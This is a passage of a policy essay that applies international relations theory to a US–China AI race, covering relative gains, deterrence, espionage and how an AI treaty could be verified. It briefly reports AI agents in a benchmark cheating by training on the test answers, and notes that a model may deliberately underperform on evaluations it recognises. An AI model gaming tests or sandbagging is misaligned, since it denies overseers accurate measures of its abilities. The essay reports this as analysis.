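In the 1980s many liberals thought that states could cooperate under anarchy if institutions helped them catch cheats. The realist Joseph Grieco replied in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) that cheating was only one of two obstacles. A state might also refuse a deal that everyone would keep, because its partner would gain more. He expressed the value of a deal to a state as

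(6) *U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*)

where *V* is the state's own gain, *W* is its rival's gain, and *k* is how much the state minds the gap between them.

Suppose a deal brings one country 10 points and its rival 14. The first country's utility, *U*, is 10 − 4*k*, where *k* is its sensitivity to the 4-point gap. *U* is 6 if *k* is 1 and −2 if *k* is 3. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, assumes that a state refuses a deal when *U* is below zero, which happens here when *k* is above 2.5. If the two countries could split the 24 points equally, there would be no gap, and both would accept at any value of *k*. Grieco therefore expected states to seek balanced deals and to compensate partners who would otherwise fall behind.

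Grieco thought *k* was always above zero, even between allies. He expected it to be higher when the partner is an old adversary, when the deal concerns security, when a state is already losing ground, and when gains in one field are easy to turn into power in others. Most of these conditions apply to the United States and China in AI. His evidence came from friendlier countries. In the 1980s the European Community held back on trade rules about government purchasing and technical standards, which Grieco attributed to fear that the Americans would gain more.

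Lieshout points out that the formula leaves out what happens if there is no deal. A state facing destruction by a common enemy will join an alliance even if its ally gains far more from it. Allowing for this, a state should accept a deal if

(7) *a* > *k* × *g*

where *a* is how much better off the deal makes it than no deal would, and *g* is how much the deal widens the gap in its rival's favour.

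If refusing the deal in the example would lead to a race that costs each country 5 points, then *a* is 15 and *g* is 4, and the first country should accept as long as *k* is below 3.75. If refusing would instead leave it with nothing while its rival gained 3 points, the deal would widen the gap by only 1, and the country should accept unless *k* is above 10. A government that expects to fall behind anyway has less reason to reject a deal because it would fall behind under it. If Chinese leaders think a race would leave them further behind, a freeze on AI is therefore somewhat easier for Beijing to accept than the present difference in compute suggests.

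### When the gap matters

Grieco listed things that affect *k*, but the formula takes *k* as given. *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell 1991) uses a simple game to show that states which care only about their own gains can still behave as if they cared about the gap between their gains and a rival's. A rival's extra gain is dangerous if the rival can later use it to attack, so concern about the gap depends on whether a state can use force and lose little by doing so.

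Suppose that each point of advantage lets the stronger country seize 3 points from the weaker one later, so an advantage of 4 would let it seize 12. If the stronger country would lose 5 points by using force, it will attack, and the weaker country will end up with 10 − 12, or −2, so it should refuse the deal. If the stronger country would lose 15 points, it won't attack, and the weaker country can safely take its 10 points. In Grieco's formula, *k* is 3 in the first case and zero in the second, although neither country's goals have changed.

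*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a post on a political science teaching blog, uses Powell's argument against realists who think anarchy alone explains why states worry about relative gains. Anarchy is constant, so it cannot explain why the United States worries more about China's gains than about Canada's. The post adds that a repeated prisoner's dilemma stops being one if either player can eliminate the other, which a decisive strategic advantage might make possible.

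The number of countries matters too. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that relative gains impede cooperation between two states but matter much less when there are more. If the example included a third country of equal concern that took no part in the deal and gained nothing, the first country would still get 10 points, but its two rivals would gain an average of 7, so on average the deal would put it ahead. Refusing would also be risky, because its partner could make the same deal with the third country. This is somewhat reassuring for middle powers that buy AI from both sides. It is less reassuring at the frontier, where there are only two serious contenders, and Snidal accepts that relative gains can matter when a few states dominate.

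Snidal also found that relative gains matter much less if the original situation is not a prisoner's dilemma, though how much less depends on the payoffs. In the first stag hunt described above, mutual restraint was worth 4, racing alone 3, and holding back alone 0. By Grieco's formula, racing alone is worth 3 + 3*k*, which is more than 4 once *k* exceeds 1/3. Even a mild concern for relative gains therefore turns that stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint and 2 for racing alone, *k* would have to exceed 4. So a shared danger can keep rivals from racing only if the benefit of avoiding it is large compared with what a lead would let one do to the other.

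Grieco disputed both models in an exchange with Powell and Snidal, *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993). He objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument and that Powell had left out other reasons a state might care about a gap. Snidal answered with a further proof that did not need the disputed assumptions. The objection to Powell is a good one for AI, because a country can coerce another without force, for instance by cutting off chips or models that the other's companies depend on. *k* would therefore stay above zero even if war were unthinkable, though it would probably be much lower.

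### How a lead of months could become decisive

Frelinger and Mueller attribute the danger of an all-out race to the expectation that the first country to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and enduring advantage. The usual argument for expecting this starts with AI that helps build better AI, which then speeds up the next round of research, and so on. Rendall and colleagues describe how this cycle could spread from software to chip design and then to chip manufacturing. They cite William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is likely if companies keep scaling up AI and nobody agrees to slow down.

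Faster research would make a short lead matter more. Suppose China is seven months behind, and American laboratories automate their research and work ten times as fast. In the seven months before China does the same, the American laboratories would make 70 months of progress at the old rate. The gap would still be seven months on the calendar, but the difference between the two countries' systems would be ten times as large. A lead measured in months can therefore look steady while it becomes more dangerous.

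The first stages of this cycle have begun. AI systems now write most of the code at the leading laboratories, and Rendall and colleagues see these coding agents' role as an early form of the cycle. They also cite PostTrainBench, a test that Rank and colleagues published in March 2026, in which AI agents carry out the later stages of training a small model by themselves. The best agent scored about 23 per cent, compared with about 51 per cent for the versions trained by companies' own staff, although an agent beat the professionals on one narrower task. Some agents cheated by training on the test answers. Each agent had only ten hours and one chip, and the best models have improved a lot since then, so the result probably understates what agents can do now.

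Writing code faster speeds up only part of a laboratory's work. If coding takes half of the laboratory's time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the work overall becomes only about 1.8 times as fast. If AI speeds up 90 per cent of the work tenfold, the work overall becomes about 5.3 times as fast, and the remaining 10 per cent then takes up more than half of the time. In AI research, much of that remainder is waiting for experiments to run, and the wait depends on how many chips the laboratory has.

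A leader would also have to turn its research into power before its rival caught up. This is easiest in cyberattacks, where a new method can be in use within days. A new way of finding submarines would need sensors, factories, ships and sea trials. If these took four years, a rival seven months behind would know about the method, and perhaps how to defeat it, long before the sensors were deployed. Rendall and colleagues note that sceptics make the same point about economic growth, since even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production. AI could shorten these steps, and robots could eventually build the factories, but a leader could not count on this in the first few months of its lead.

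### Would nuclear deterrence survive?

The strongest reason to doubt that a lead would be decisive is that both countries have nuclear weapons. In an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued that whether nuclear deterrence survives will shape the risks and stakes of the competition. This follows from Powell's reasoning, since nuclear retaliation is the main reason a great power would suffer heavily from using force against another.

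Aschenbrenner predicts that a superintelligence could find a rival's nuclear weapons with better sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, think this is possible but far from certain. Nuclear weapons use old and fairly simple technology, and the warheads are not connected to any network an intruder could enter. Submarines are hard to find because they are small compared with the ocean, and physics limits how much anyone can learn from faint sounds in churning water. The systems that transmit launch orders may be easier to attack.

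Fearon goes further in the Perry World House collection, doubting that AGI would help a country take large amounts of territory from a nuclear-armed state, because the defender only needs to be able to destroy some of the attacker's cities. It could do so without AGI of its own, with missiles or with bombs smuggled into those cities in advance. Fearon also cites Edward Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), which concludes that AI probably couldn't make a disarming first strike possible.

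A disarming strike on China would be very hard to carry out, as a rough calculation shows. China has about 600 nuclear warheads. If an American first strike destroyed 90 per cent of them and a missile shield had a 99 per cent chance of stopping each of the remaining 60, there would still be about a 45 per cent chance that at least one got through. No existing defence comes close to that performance, and an American president would have to trust the shield without a realistic test.

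Superintelligence might find a way to defeat a rival's defences that nobody has thought of. Rendall and colleagues compare people who speculate about this to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. The comparison is a fair reason for humility, but it cannot show that any particular defence would fail. Goldstein and Salib think the most common mistake about AI is to underestimate how much it could change the world, and the second most common is to assume it could do anything.

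Countries that feared for their deterrents would also react. Goldstein and Salib think the United States might let more people order a launch, so that an enemy could not paralyse its forces by killing the president. Others might build their own versions of the Soviet dead hand. These steps would make a disarming strike harder but increase the risk of accidental war. A lead in AI could therefore make both countries less safe even if it were useless for conquest.

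Even if deterrence holds, the country ahead in AI could gain a good deal. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because Ukraine's fate did not threaten American survival. Goldstein and Salib infer that a country with much better AI could win wars in third countries without attacking its rival's homeland. If the United States lost the race, it could still defend its own territory, but it could not credibly threaten nuclear war over the South China Sea. This makes Taiwan the most important case. Neither government is certain that the other would use nuclear weapons over the island, so a conventional advantage lasting even two or three years could decide who controls it.

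### What a rival can copy

Rendall and colleagues report the view that espionage would make any advantage short-lived. There is some historical support for this, as spies in the American programme helped the Soviet Union test an atomic bomb four years after the United States did. A trained AI model should be easier to steal than a bomb design because it is a file, and whoever steals it can run it immediately.

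Companies can also learn from a rival's model by collecting its answers, as Anthropic has accused several Chinese firms of doing, and many developers publish their models outright. R. David Edelman, a former White House official, said on Hass's podcast that some American companies are uneasy about Chinese open models but use them anyway, because they cost about 5 per cent as much as American ones and are good enough for simple work. If most uses of AI need only last year's capabilities, a one-year lead gives little power over countries that can get last year's models cheaply.

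Other technologies have been much harder to copy. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue that modern weapons have become too complex to copy from stolen plans alone. Imperial Germany could catch up with British battleships in a decade or so, but China has struggled for much longer to make jet engines as good as American ones, partly because much of the necessary knowledge is in the heads of experienced engineers.

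AI combines the two kinds of technology. Models are easy to copy, but the chips that run them, like jet engines, are hard to copy. A country that stole the best American model would not get the American data centres, and with one-sixteenth of the compute it could run roughly one-sixteenth as many copies. This might not matter for designing a single cyberattack, but it would matter a lot if the copies were doing research. If the pace of research rose with the square root of the number of AI researchers, the country with 16 times as many would still move four times as fast. A lead in models may last only a few months, but a lead in compute could last as long as the follower has trouble making chips.

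The available measurements fit this picture reasonably well. Chinese laboratories have stayed within about a year of the American ones since 2023 while using a small fraction of the compute. Edelman says the estimated lead could be three, six or eighteen months, depending on whom one asks. Copying and clever engineering have evidently made up for much of the shortage of compute so far. But these comparisons mostly test single models on set problems, so they are weak evidence of which country could put a million AI workers to use at once. They also leave out unreleased systems, where a dangerous lead would probably appear first.

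### Ding and the slow spread of technology

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts that being first matters as much as people in a race assume. His *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) examines general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which improve over a long period and have uses throughout the economy. Ding argues that the largest gains go to the country that spreads such a technology most widely through its own economy, which takes decades. The more common view is that a country rises by inventing a new technology and dominating the industry that makes it.

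Electricity, for example, took decades to spread through American factories. Edison opened his first commercial power station in New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the factories' mechanical power. Their share reached about half around 1920. Factory owners had to replace buildings designed around a central steam engine and work out a new layout in which each machine had its own motor.

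Ding tests his argument on three industrial revolutions. In the first, France had scientists as good as Britain's, but Britain pulled ahead because it had more mechanics who could build, repair and adapt iron machinery. In the second, Germany dominated the new chemical industry, but the United States became the leading economy by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts from one industry to another, helped by colleges that trained large numbers of mechanical engineers. In the third, Japan took the lead in consumer electronics and memory chips during the 1980s. Many Americans expected Japan's economy to overtake their own, but it didn't, which Ding attributes largely to the faster spread of computers and programming skills through the American economy.

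If AI follows this pattern, a lead of a few months at the frontier will matter little, and a good supply of ordinary engineers will matter more than a handful of brilliant researchers. Relative gains should also be less of a worry, because a six-month pause is minor in a process that lasts thirty years, and either country could recover from a poor bargain. Ding and Allan Dafoe make a similar case about armed forces in *Engines of Power* (2023), arguing that electricity changed warfare profoundly, but slowly and mostly through the wider economy.

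Three cases cannot prove a theory this broad, and Germany and Japan also fell short for other reasons, including two lost wars and a property crash. Still, Ding's explanation is more convincing than one based on who invented what, because Germany and Japan were ahead in the industries that contemporaries watched most closely.

AI might spread faster than electricity did, because a company can start using a new model the day it comes out, whereas factories had to buy motors and rebuild. AI could also do some of the engineering that adoption requires, which would weaken the part of Ding's theory that depends on training people. His theory also concerns which economy leads after several decades, so it gives little guidance about a breakthrough that let one country disarm or cripple another within a year, before diffusion had much effect. Whether Ding or Aschenbrenner is the better guide depends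 mainly on how much AI speeds up research and how soon the results come into use.

Ding's approach does not obviously favour China, despite Beijing's enthusiasm for applications. He has argued that China is much better at producing new technology than at spreading it through its economy. Microsoft estimated that in the second half of 2025 about 28 per cent of working-age people in the United States used AI tools, compared with about 16 per cent in China. The Chinese figure is less reliable because Microsoft has much less data on the use of Chinese services. China's lead in industrial robots suggests that it may be better at adopting AI in factories than in offices.

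### What each government seems to believe

American officials talk as if winning would be decisive. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that China is trailing substantially, and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum has said that the United States cannot lose the "AI arms race". In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. The administration's 2025 action plan is called *Winning the Race*.

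American policy has been less consistent. Rendall and colleagues point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 under certain conditions. A government that was sure the first superintelligence would settle the balance of power would be unlikely to sell its rival the means to build one. Officials may believe a lead brings money and influence without believing it brings domination. Edelman thinks people in Washington often use talk of a race to justify policies after the fact, such as building more power stations.

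The Chinese government emphasizes putting AI to use. Edelman said that American laboratories are chasing the prize, while the Chinese government and its laboratories are chasing the application. Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under Joe Biden, also wrote in January 2026 that the two countries have different aims. Chan compared Beijing's plans for AI to its earlier approach to computers and the internet, which it considered most valuable once they had spread through society. A State Council plan of August 2025 aims for the use of AI agents and AI-equipped devices to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030.

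China's behaviour over chips is better evidence of what it expects from AI than its slogans are. At times Beijing has discouraged Chinese companies from buying American chips that Washington was willing to let them buy, so that they would buy Chinese ones. That makes sense if Beijing is preparing for decades of competition, but it would be strange if it expected superintelligence to decide everything within two or three years. A secret programme is possible, but it would need many of the same scarce chips.

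The difference in aims could make a bargain easier. If Beijing cares mostly about using AI in factories and hospitals, a limit on the most advanced training runs would hurt it less than Washington might assume, and it would value access to safe, useful models more. Washington could offer such models without giving up what it most fears losing. The opportunity may not last. Chan noted that some founders of Chinese AI companies already talk about AGI, and Edelman thought the idea of a race was more firmly built into policy in China than in the United States. If American systems began to improve at the pace Aschenbrenner predicted, Chinese leaders could conclude that they had been wrong to focus on applications, and their *k* would rise just as an agreement became most urgent.

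## Could the two sides check an agreement on AI?

Even if Washington and Beijing agreed on a limit for AI, each would worry that the other was secretly breaking it. In *The False Promise of International Institutions*, Mearsheimer (1994) treats this fear of cheating as one of two main obstacles to cooperation, along with concern about relative gains. He thinks the fear is worst in military matters, where a state that cheats can quickly change the balance of power and the other side may find out too late to recover.

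### Do institutions help?

Mearsheimer was attacking liberal institutionalism, the theory that international rules and organisations help self-interested states to cooperate. In his view, powerful states write the rules to suit themselves, so the rules mostly reflect the balance of power and do little on their own to keep the peace. He credited the peace in Cold War Europe to the balance between the superpowers, and regarded NATO as a tool the Americans used to maintain that balance. He also complained that institutionalists had mainly studied trade and the environment, where being cheated rarely threatens a state's survival.

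The Harvard political scientists Keohane and Martin (1995) replied in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory* that the theory should work well for security, because institutions mainly provide information. If a state can find out what its rivals are doing, it has less need to assume the worst about them. Institutions can also reveal who is gaining more from a deal, which should matter to anyone concerned about relative gains. They also pointed out that Mearsheimer had expected NATO and the European Community to weaken after the Cold War, but that both were taking in new members.

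Mearsheimer's forecast was wrong, but NATO's members are allies, so its survival is weak evidence about whether rivals can check on each other. Keohane and Martin accept that institutions achieve nothing when two states' interests are completely opposed, and Mearsheimer allows for some arms control between rivals. They disagree about how often rivals can cooperate. The best evidence comes from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union repeatedly tried arms control despite opposed political systems and very little trust.

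### Four attempts to control weapons

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would control uranium mines and every plant that could make material for a bomb. Its inspectors could have gone almost anywhere, and no country could have used a veto to escape punishment. The United States would have given up its own bombs, but only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. The talks stalled, and the Soviets tested their own bomb in 1949.

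Historians blame several things for this failure, including secrecy and American domestic politics. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. That is plausible, since the Soviets would have had to stop their research while the Americans kept what they had learned. Better inspections would not have solved this problem, and Beijing would face a similar one under a freeze on AI.

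The next attempt was more modest. In May 1972 the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) ended with an agreement that froze the two countries' numbers of long-range missile launchers for five years. On the same day they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which allowed each country two sites with 100 interceptors each, later cut to one site. Each side monitored the other with satellites rather than inspectors, and both promised not to interfere with the satellites or hide missiles from them. The two countries had failed to agree on a similar freeze in 1964, and *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes the difference to better satellites.

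The United States and the Soviet Union broadly kept to the numerical limits. But SALT I limited launchers rather than warheads, so both countries put several warheads on each missile, and their arsenals kept growing. The Soviets also built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the ABM Treaty did not allow one. American satellites found it in 1983, and Moscow admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to take the radar down. The ABM Treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew to build missile defences.

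The Biological Weapons Convention, which both governments signed a few weeks before the missile agreements, went very differently. It banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but provided for no inspections. A country that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviets secretly expanded their programme until it employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organisation. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments were suspicious but learned the programme's size only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected in 1989.

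The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all US and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them by mid-1991. Satellites could not check the ban reliably, because many missiles sat on trucks that could move at night. Inspectors therefore counted the missiles, watched crews destroy them, and made short-notice visits for ten years afterwards. Each country also stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories.

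Coe and Vaynman describe how inspections nearly prevented the treaty. The Americans first demanded access "anytime anywhere", then realised that they did not want to give Soviet inspectors the same access to their own weapons plants. They settled for a narrower scheme, in which a sensor at the Soviet factory could show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Everyone understood that the Soviets could still hide some violations. The treaty held for about two decades. Inspections ended in 2001. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile and withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

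### Why some agreements held

The Soviet form of government cannot explain these differences. Leonid Brezhnev's government signed the missile agreements and the biological weapons ban within two months of each other. It mostly kept the missile agreements but flagrantly broke the biological weapons ban. Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms clearly made the INF inspections easier to accept, but the secret biological programme continued under him too.

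How easily the Soviets could hide a weapon explains much more. A missile silo is large, stays where it is and has no civilian use, whereas a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or anthrax. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) call how easily an outsider can tell a military use from a civilian one "distinguishability". They also consider how far a technology is integrated into ordinary industry, because the inspectors of an integrated industry will see many secrets unrelated to weapons.

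Moscow also had less to lose by breaking the biological ban than by breaking limits on missiles. The United States had already given up its biological weapons unilaterally in 1969, so Soviet cheating did not put a valuable American concession at risk. If the Soviets had cheated on a large scale on missile numbers, the Americans could have built more missiles too. China has similarly kept its promises best when others could see a violation and the Party gave up little.

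Experts disagree about how much the successful agreements achieved. Wolfsthal (2020), in *Why Arms Control?*, argues that verified agreements probably kept the nuclear arms race from getting worse. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research institute, objects that the US government is usually so keen to protect the arms control process that it overlooks violations and keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. Krasnoyarsk fits this description only partly, because the Reagan administration complained loudly. Even so, the Soviet admission took six years. A radar takes years to build, which leaves time to argue, but if a dispute about an illegal training run took six years to resolve, the resulting AI would be long obsolete or already in control of events.

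### The trade-off between transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman argue that states refuse arms control because inspectors who can see whether a country is cheating can also see how to attack it. The usual realist explanation, fear of cheating, is not enough in their view, because states could address that fear by letting inspectors go everywhere, which would cost very little compared with an arms race.

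Their clearest example is Iraq. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, especially at his palaces and at the office that had been hiding the weapons. American officials took this as a sign of guilt. But the same office also protected Saddam, the United States was encouraging plots to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed its own people in inspection teams. Iraq therefore had good reason to keep inspectors out even with no weapons to hide, and the resulting doubt helped cause the 2003 war.

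In a simplified version of Coe and Vaynman's model, a state that could secretly build a banned weapon keeps the agreement if

(8) [*s* + *t*(1 − *s*)] × *D* ≥ *s* × *A* − *b*

where *s* is the chance that the secret project succeeds this year, *t* is the chance that monitors catch it if it doesn't, *D* is what the agreement is worth to the state, *A* is how much better off the weapon would leave it than having no agreement, and *b* is the cost of the project. The state loses the agreement if monitors catch it or if it succeeds, because success reveals the cheating.

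Suppose *D* is 10, *A* is 30 and *b* is 1. If the project has a 20 per cent chance of success, monitors need about a 38 per cent chance of catching it. If the project's chance of success is 30 per cent, they need about 71 per cent. Suppose also that monitors who could raise *t* above 50 per cent would learn so much that their own government would rather attack than keep the agreement. The two countries could then control a project with a 20 per cent chance of success, but not one with a 30 per cent chance.

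AI that speeds up research would make this harder, because a secret project would be more likely to succeed before anyone noticed and would be worth more if it succeeded. In the model, though, an agreement would be possible however strong the temptation to cheat, if monitoring revealed nothing except whether a state was cheating. Much recent research on AI verification is an attempt to build such monitoring.

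The trade-off also gives realists a reason to care about forms of government, because a closed state has more secrets that inspectors might uncover. During the Cold War, the Americans usually asked for inspections and the Soviets resisted, partly because the Soviets could learn a good deal about the United States without them. China would probably resist for the same reason, even if it intended to comply.

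### What each side could see

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its research on the subject says that countries limiting AI would need to know where the chips are, how their owners use them, and what the resulting models can do. These are roughly in order from easiest to hardest to check.

The largest data centres are easy to find. A hundred thousand advanced chips, with their cooling, draw about 150 megawatts, as much as a small city, and need power lines and cooling equipment that satellites can see. A thousand draw around 1.5 megawatts, which an ordinary factory might use. Counting chips is harder, although inspectors could start at the few factories that make the best ones. If a country owned five million chips and the inspectors' count was 2 per cent too low, 100,000 chips would be missing from their records, enough for a very large training run.

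Inspectors would then have to work out what the chips in known data centres were doing. A limit on training would presumably still allow companies to run existing models, and the same chips can be used for both. Chips that train a large model together exchange enormous amounts of data, more than chips answering separate users' questions need to. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead, therefore proposes restricting the connections between chips and keeping monitors on site continuously. It notes that American slaughterhouses already cannot operate unless government inspectors are present.

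Software can also recognise training from signs such as power use and network traffic. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites a test in which it identified AI training correctly 95 per cent of the time. In a data centre that ran 1,000 jobs a day, a 5 per cent error rate would still mean 50 mistakes a day. The owners in that test were not trying to fool anyone, and Ansari found no systematic test against people who were. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) begins to address this problem, using measurements of the electric current entering an Nvidia H200 chip, including cases in which the experimenter hid training inside supposedly ordinary use. Inspectors might have to check a hundred thousand chips in a country that wants to deceive them, which would be much harder than checking one in a laboratory.

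Governments could also test finished models, for instance to see whether they help people make biological weapons. In a recent demonstration, the non-profit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic ran tests in which each side's data stayed hidden from the other. Harack (2026) explains in *AI Verification* that the developer wants to protect its model, while the tester wants to protect its questions, because a developer who knew them could train the model to pass and because questions about weapons may themselves be dangerous. But a passed test is weaker evidence of compliance than a destroyed missile, because a model that can recognise a test may deliberately do badly on it, and its owner can train it further afterwards.

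Inspectors would struggle most with improvements in algorithms. Suppose a treaty limits the compute used to train a model, and better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year. After two years, a training run one-ninth the size could produce a model as capable as the one the treaty was meant to prevent, without breaking the treaty. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit, which would then cover more small data centres that are easy to hide. A developer can also improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer on each question, which a limit on training would not restrict.

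*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sensibly confines its proposals to projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. It describes six partly independent ways of checking such projects, some based on hardware and some on people, so that a cheat would have to defeat all of them. These checks would probably catch an attempt to train the next frontier model in a known data centre, but they would not catch a small team that had found a much more efficient method.

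### What is ready and what would take years

| Method | What it could reveal | When it could be ready | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites, power records and spying | Large data centres | Now | Usually can't show what the chips are doing |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Hidden projects and false declarations | Soon | People may lie or be too frightened to talk |
| Security features in existing chips | Which program ran on which data | Now, on newer chips | May not withstand attack by a great power |
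| Sensors and network taps outside the chips | Whether the work matches what the owner declared | Months to build, years to install widely | Unproven against a determined state |
| New meters inside the chips | How much computing each chip has done | About 5½ to 8 years | Hard to prove that a chip has no hidden functions |

The last figure comes from an estimate, cited by Ansari, that the new chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread. He concludes that the tools a treaty would need most are the least developed. They also depend on a few firms making nearly all the advanced chips, which may no longer be the case by the time the tools are ready. If China succeeds in building its own chip industry, an American-designed meter will be of little use there.

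In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful because they would put most of the new equipment outside the chips. Simple devices on a data centre's network could record a kind of fingerprint of all the data that passed through. The owner would later hand over the data to a neutral data centre that both countries guarded. Computers there would check that the data matched the fingerprints and that the work had followed the rules, then report only the result. Both sides could inspect these devices much more easily than an advanced chip, because older and simpler factories could make them.

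Harack and colleagues judge that nobody could verify compliance with rules for data centres today, but that five years of serious effort would make it possible. They assume that algorithms improve quickly and that countries can train models across many small sites, both of which make verification harder. They are much less hopeful about AI in weapons, because armies move weapons around and will not let foreigners inspect them. Agreements to share information about AI risks are already feasible, provided each country accepts that the other may misuse what it learns.

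Several parts of the scheme remain unproven. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record a data centre's traffic even if there is no processor that both sides trust, but others would still have to work out from the recordings whether the owner had complied. Nobody has built the neutral data centre. It would hold some of both countries' most valuable secrets, and each would suspect the other of trying to break in.

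Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical inspections can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet, so an emergency agreement would not have to wait five years. But Coe and Vaynman's theory predicts that governments will resist letting inspectors walk around their data centres. The technology matters mostly because it could make checks tolerable to the country being checked.

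### How much checking is enough?

In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to enforce a ban on all nuclear tests, and the Americans wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. The two governments never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) uses the episode to argue that scientists can estimate how likely a monitor is to miss something, but governments decide how much of that risk to accept. Opponents of an agreement can always think of another way to cheat and demand more access to rule it out.

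Daley expects AI to make this worse. Software that detects an illegal training run can also use the same records to infer how a laboratory schedules its experiments or how quickly a country could mobilise its computers. He expects the inspected country to share less for fear of revealing such things, which would leave more doubt and give opponents a reason to demand more. Better monitoring could therefore make an agreement harder to reach. He proposes that engineers measure what each method gives away as well as what it detects, and that the inspected country be allowed to check what the monitors keep.

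Daley also suggests a smaller bargain, in which the two countries would declare their large training runs in advance without limiting them, so that each had some warning of what the other was doing. This would require less of both and let them test the equipment on something less vital than a cap. But he concedes that a country which expected its lead to become decisive would have no reason to warn its rival. The proposal is most useful if a lead in AI brings only moderate power, but that is also when a surprise would do the least harm.

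### Is AI enough like nuclear weapons?

Proposals for checking an AI agreement draw heavily on nuclear history and often take the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model. Its inspectors check that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Hatz found that most studies of an "IAEA for AI" stress its limits. Private companies lead AI development, and software changes faster than international bodies do.

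Advanced chips resemble uranium in that both are physical, hard to make and necessary for the dangerous product. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) therefore suggests that inspectors concentrate on the largest groups of chips. But chips give off no radiation to help inspectors find them, and the theft of one trained model can undo years of careful control. An inventory may reveal a theft of plutonium, but it would not reveal that someone had copied a model, because the owner still has the original.

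Hatz argues that the nuclear comparison is still useful because it supplies ideas about deterrence, warnings about what fails, and examples of bold proposals that serious people once considered. She is right that the two technologies don't have to be alike for the comparison to be useful, but a lesson from nuclear arms control applies to AI only if the conditions behind it are present there too. The Baruch Plan's failure is a good warning for AI because it came largely from one country's fear of being locked into second place. The success of satellite monitoring in 1972 is a much weaker reason for hope because it depended on silos that nobody could move or copy.

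Nuclear history also suggests that governments can prepare to check an agreement long before they are ready to sign one. In 1976 scientists from rival countries began working together to detect underground nuclear tests, and over two decades they developed methods that later went into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Governments have much less time to prepare for an agreement on AI. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the American government to build the capacity to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, wants the government to use its dialogue with China to start preparing ways to check an agreement.

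## What the United States and China have done since 2018

That dialogue is only a few months old, and neither government has agreed to limit its AI. The rivalry began in earnest in 2018, when Washington moved against Chinese telecommunications companies. The table shows the behaviour to expect under each theory. These expectations are inferences, since few of the theorists made forecasts about chips.

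| Theory | Chip sales to China | China's response to controls | Talks | Binding limits on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive realism | The United States withholds whatever would help China catch up | Retaliation wherever China is strong, and a drive to make its own chips | On accidents and crises | None that cost the leader its lead |
| Defensive realism | Narrow controls if leaders are prudent, broad ones if they misread China | Broad controls provoke countermeasures, and restraint calms things down | Useful, above all if they include costly signals | Possible if each side can check on the other |
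| Theories of rising and declining powers | Controls tighten as the shift in power speeds up | Strongest when China fears falling behind for good | Promises about future conduct carry little weight | Unlikely during a rapid shift |
| Liberalism | Controls on an authoritarian rival, with companies lobbying for exceptions | Depends on the Party's interests as well as the country's | Shallow while China remains secretive | Hard until Beijing becomes more open |

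Export controls alone do little to show which theory is right, because all four are consistent with them. Sales of advanced chips and binding limits are better tests.

### Huawei

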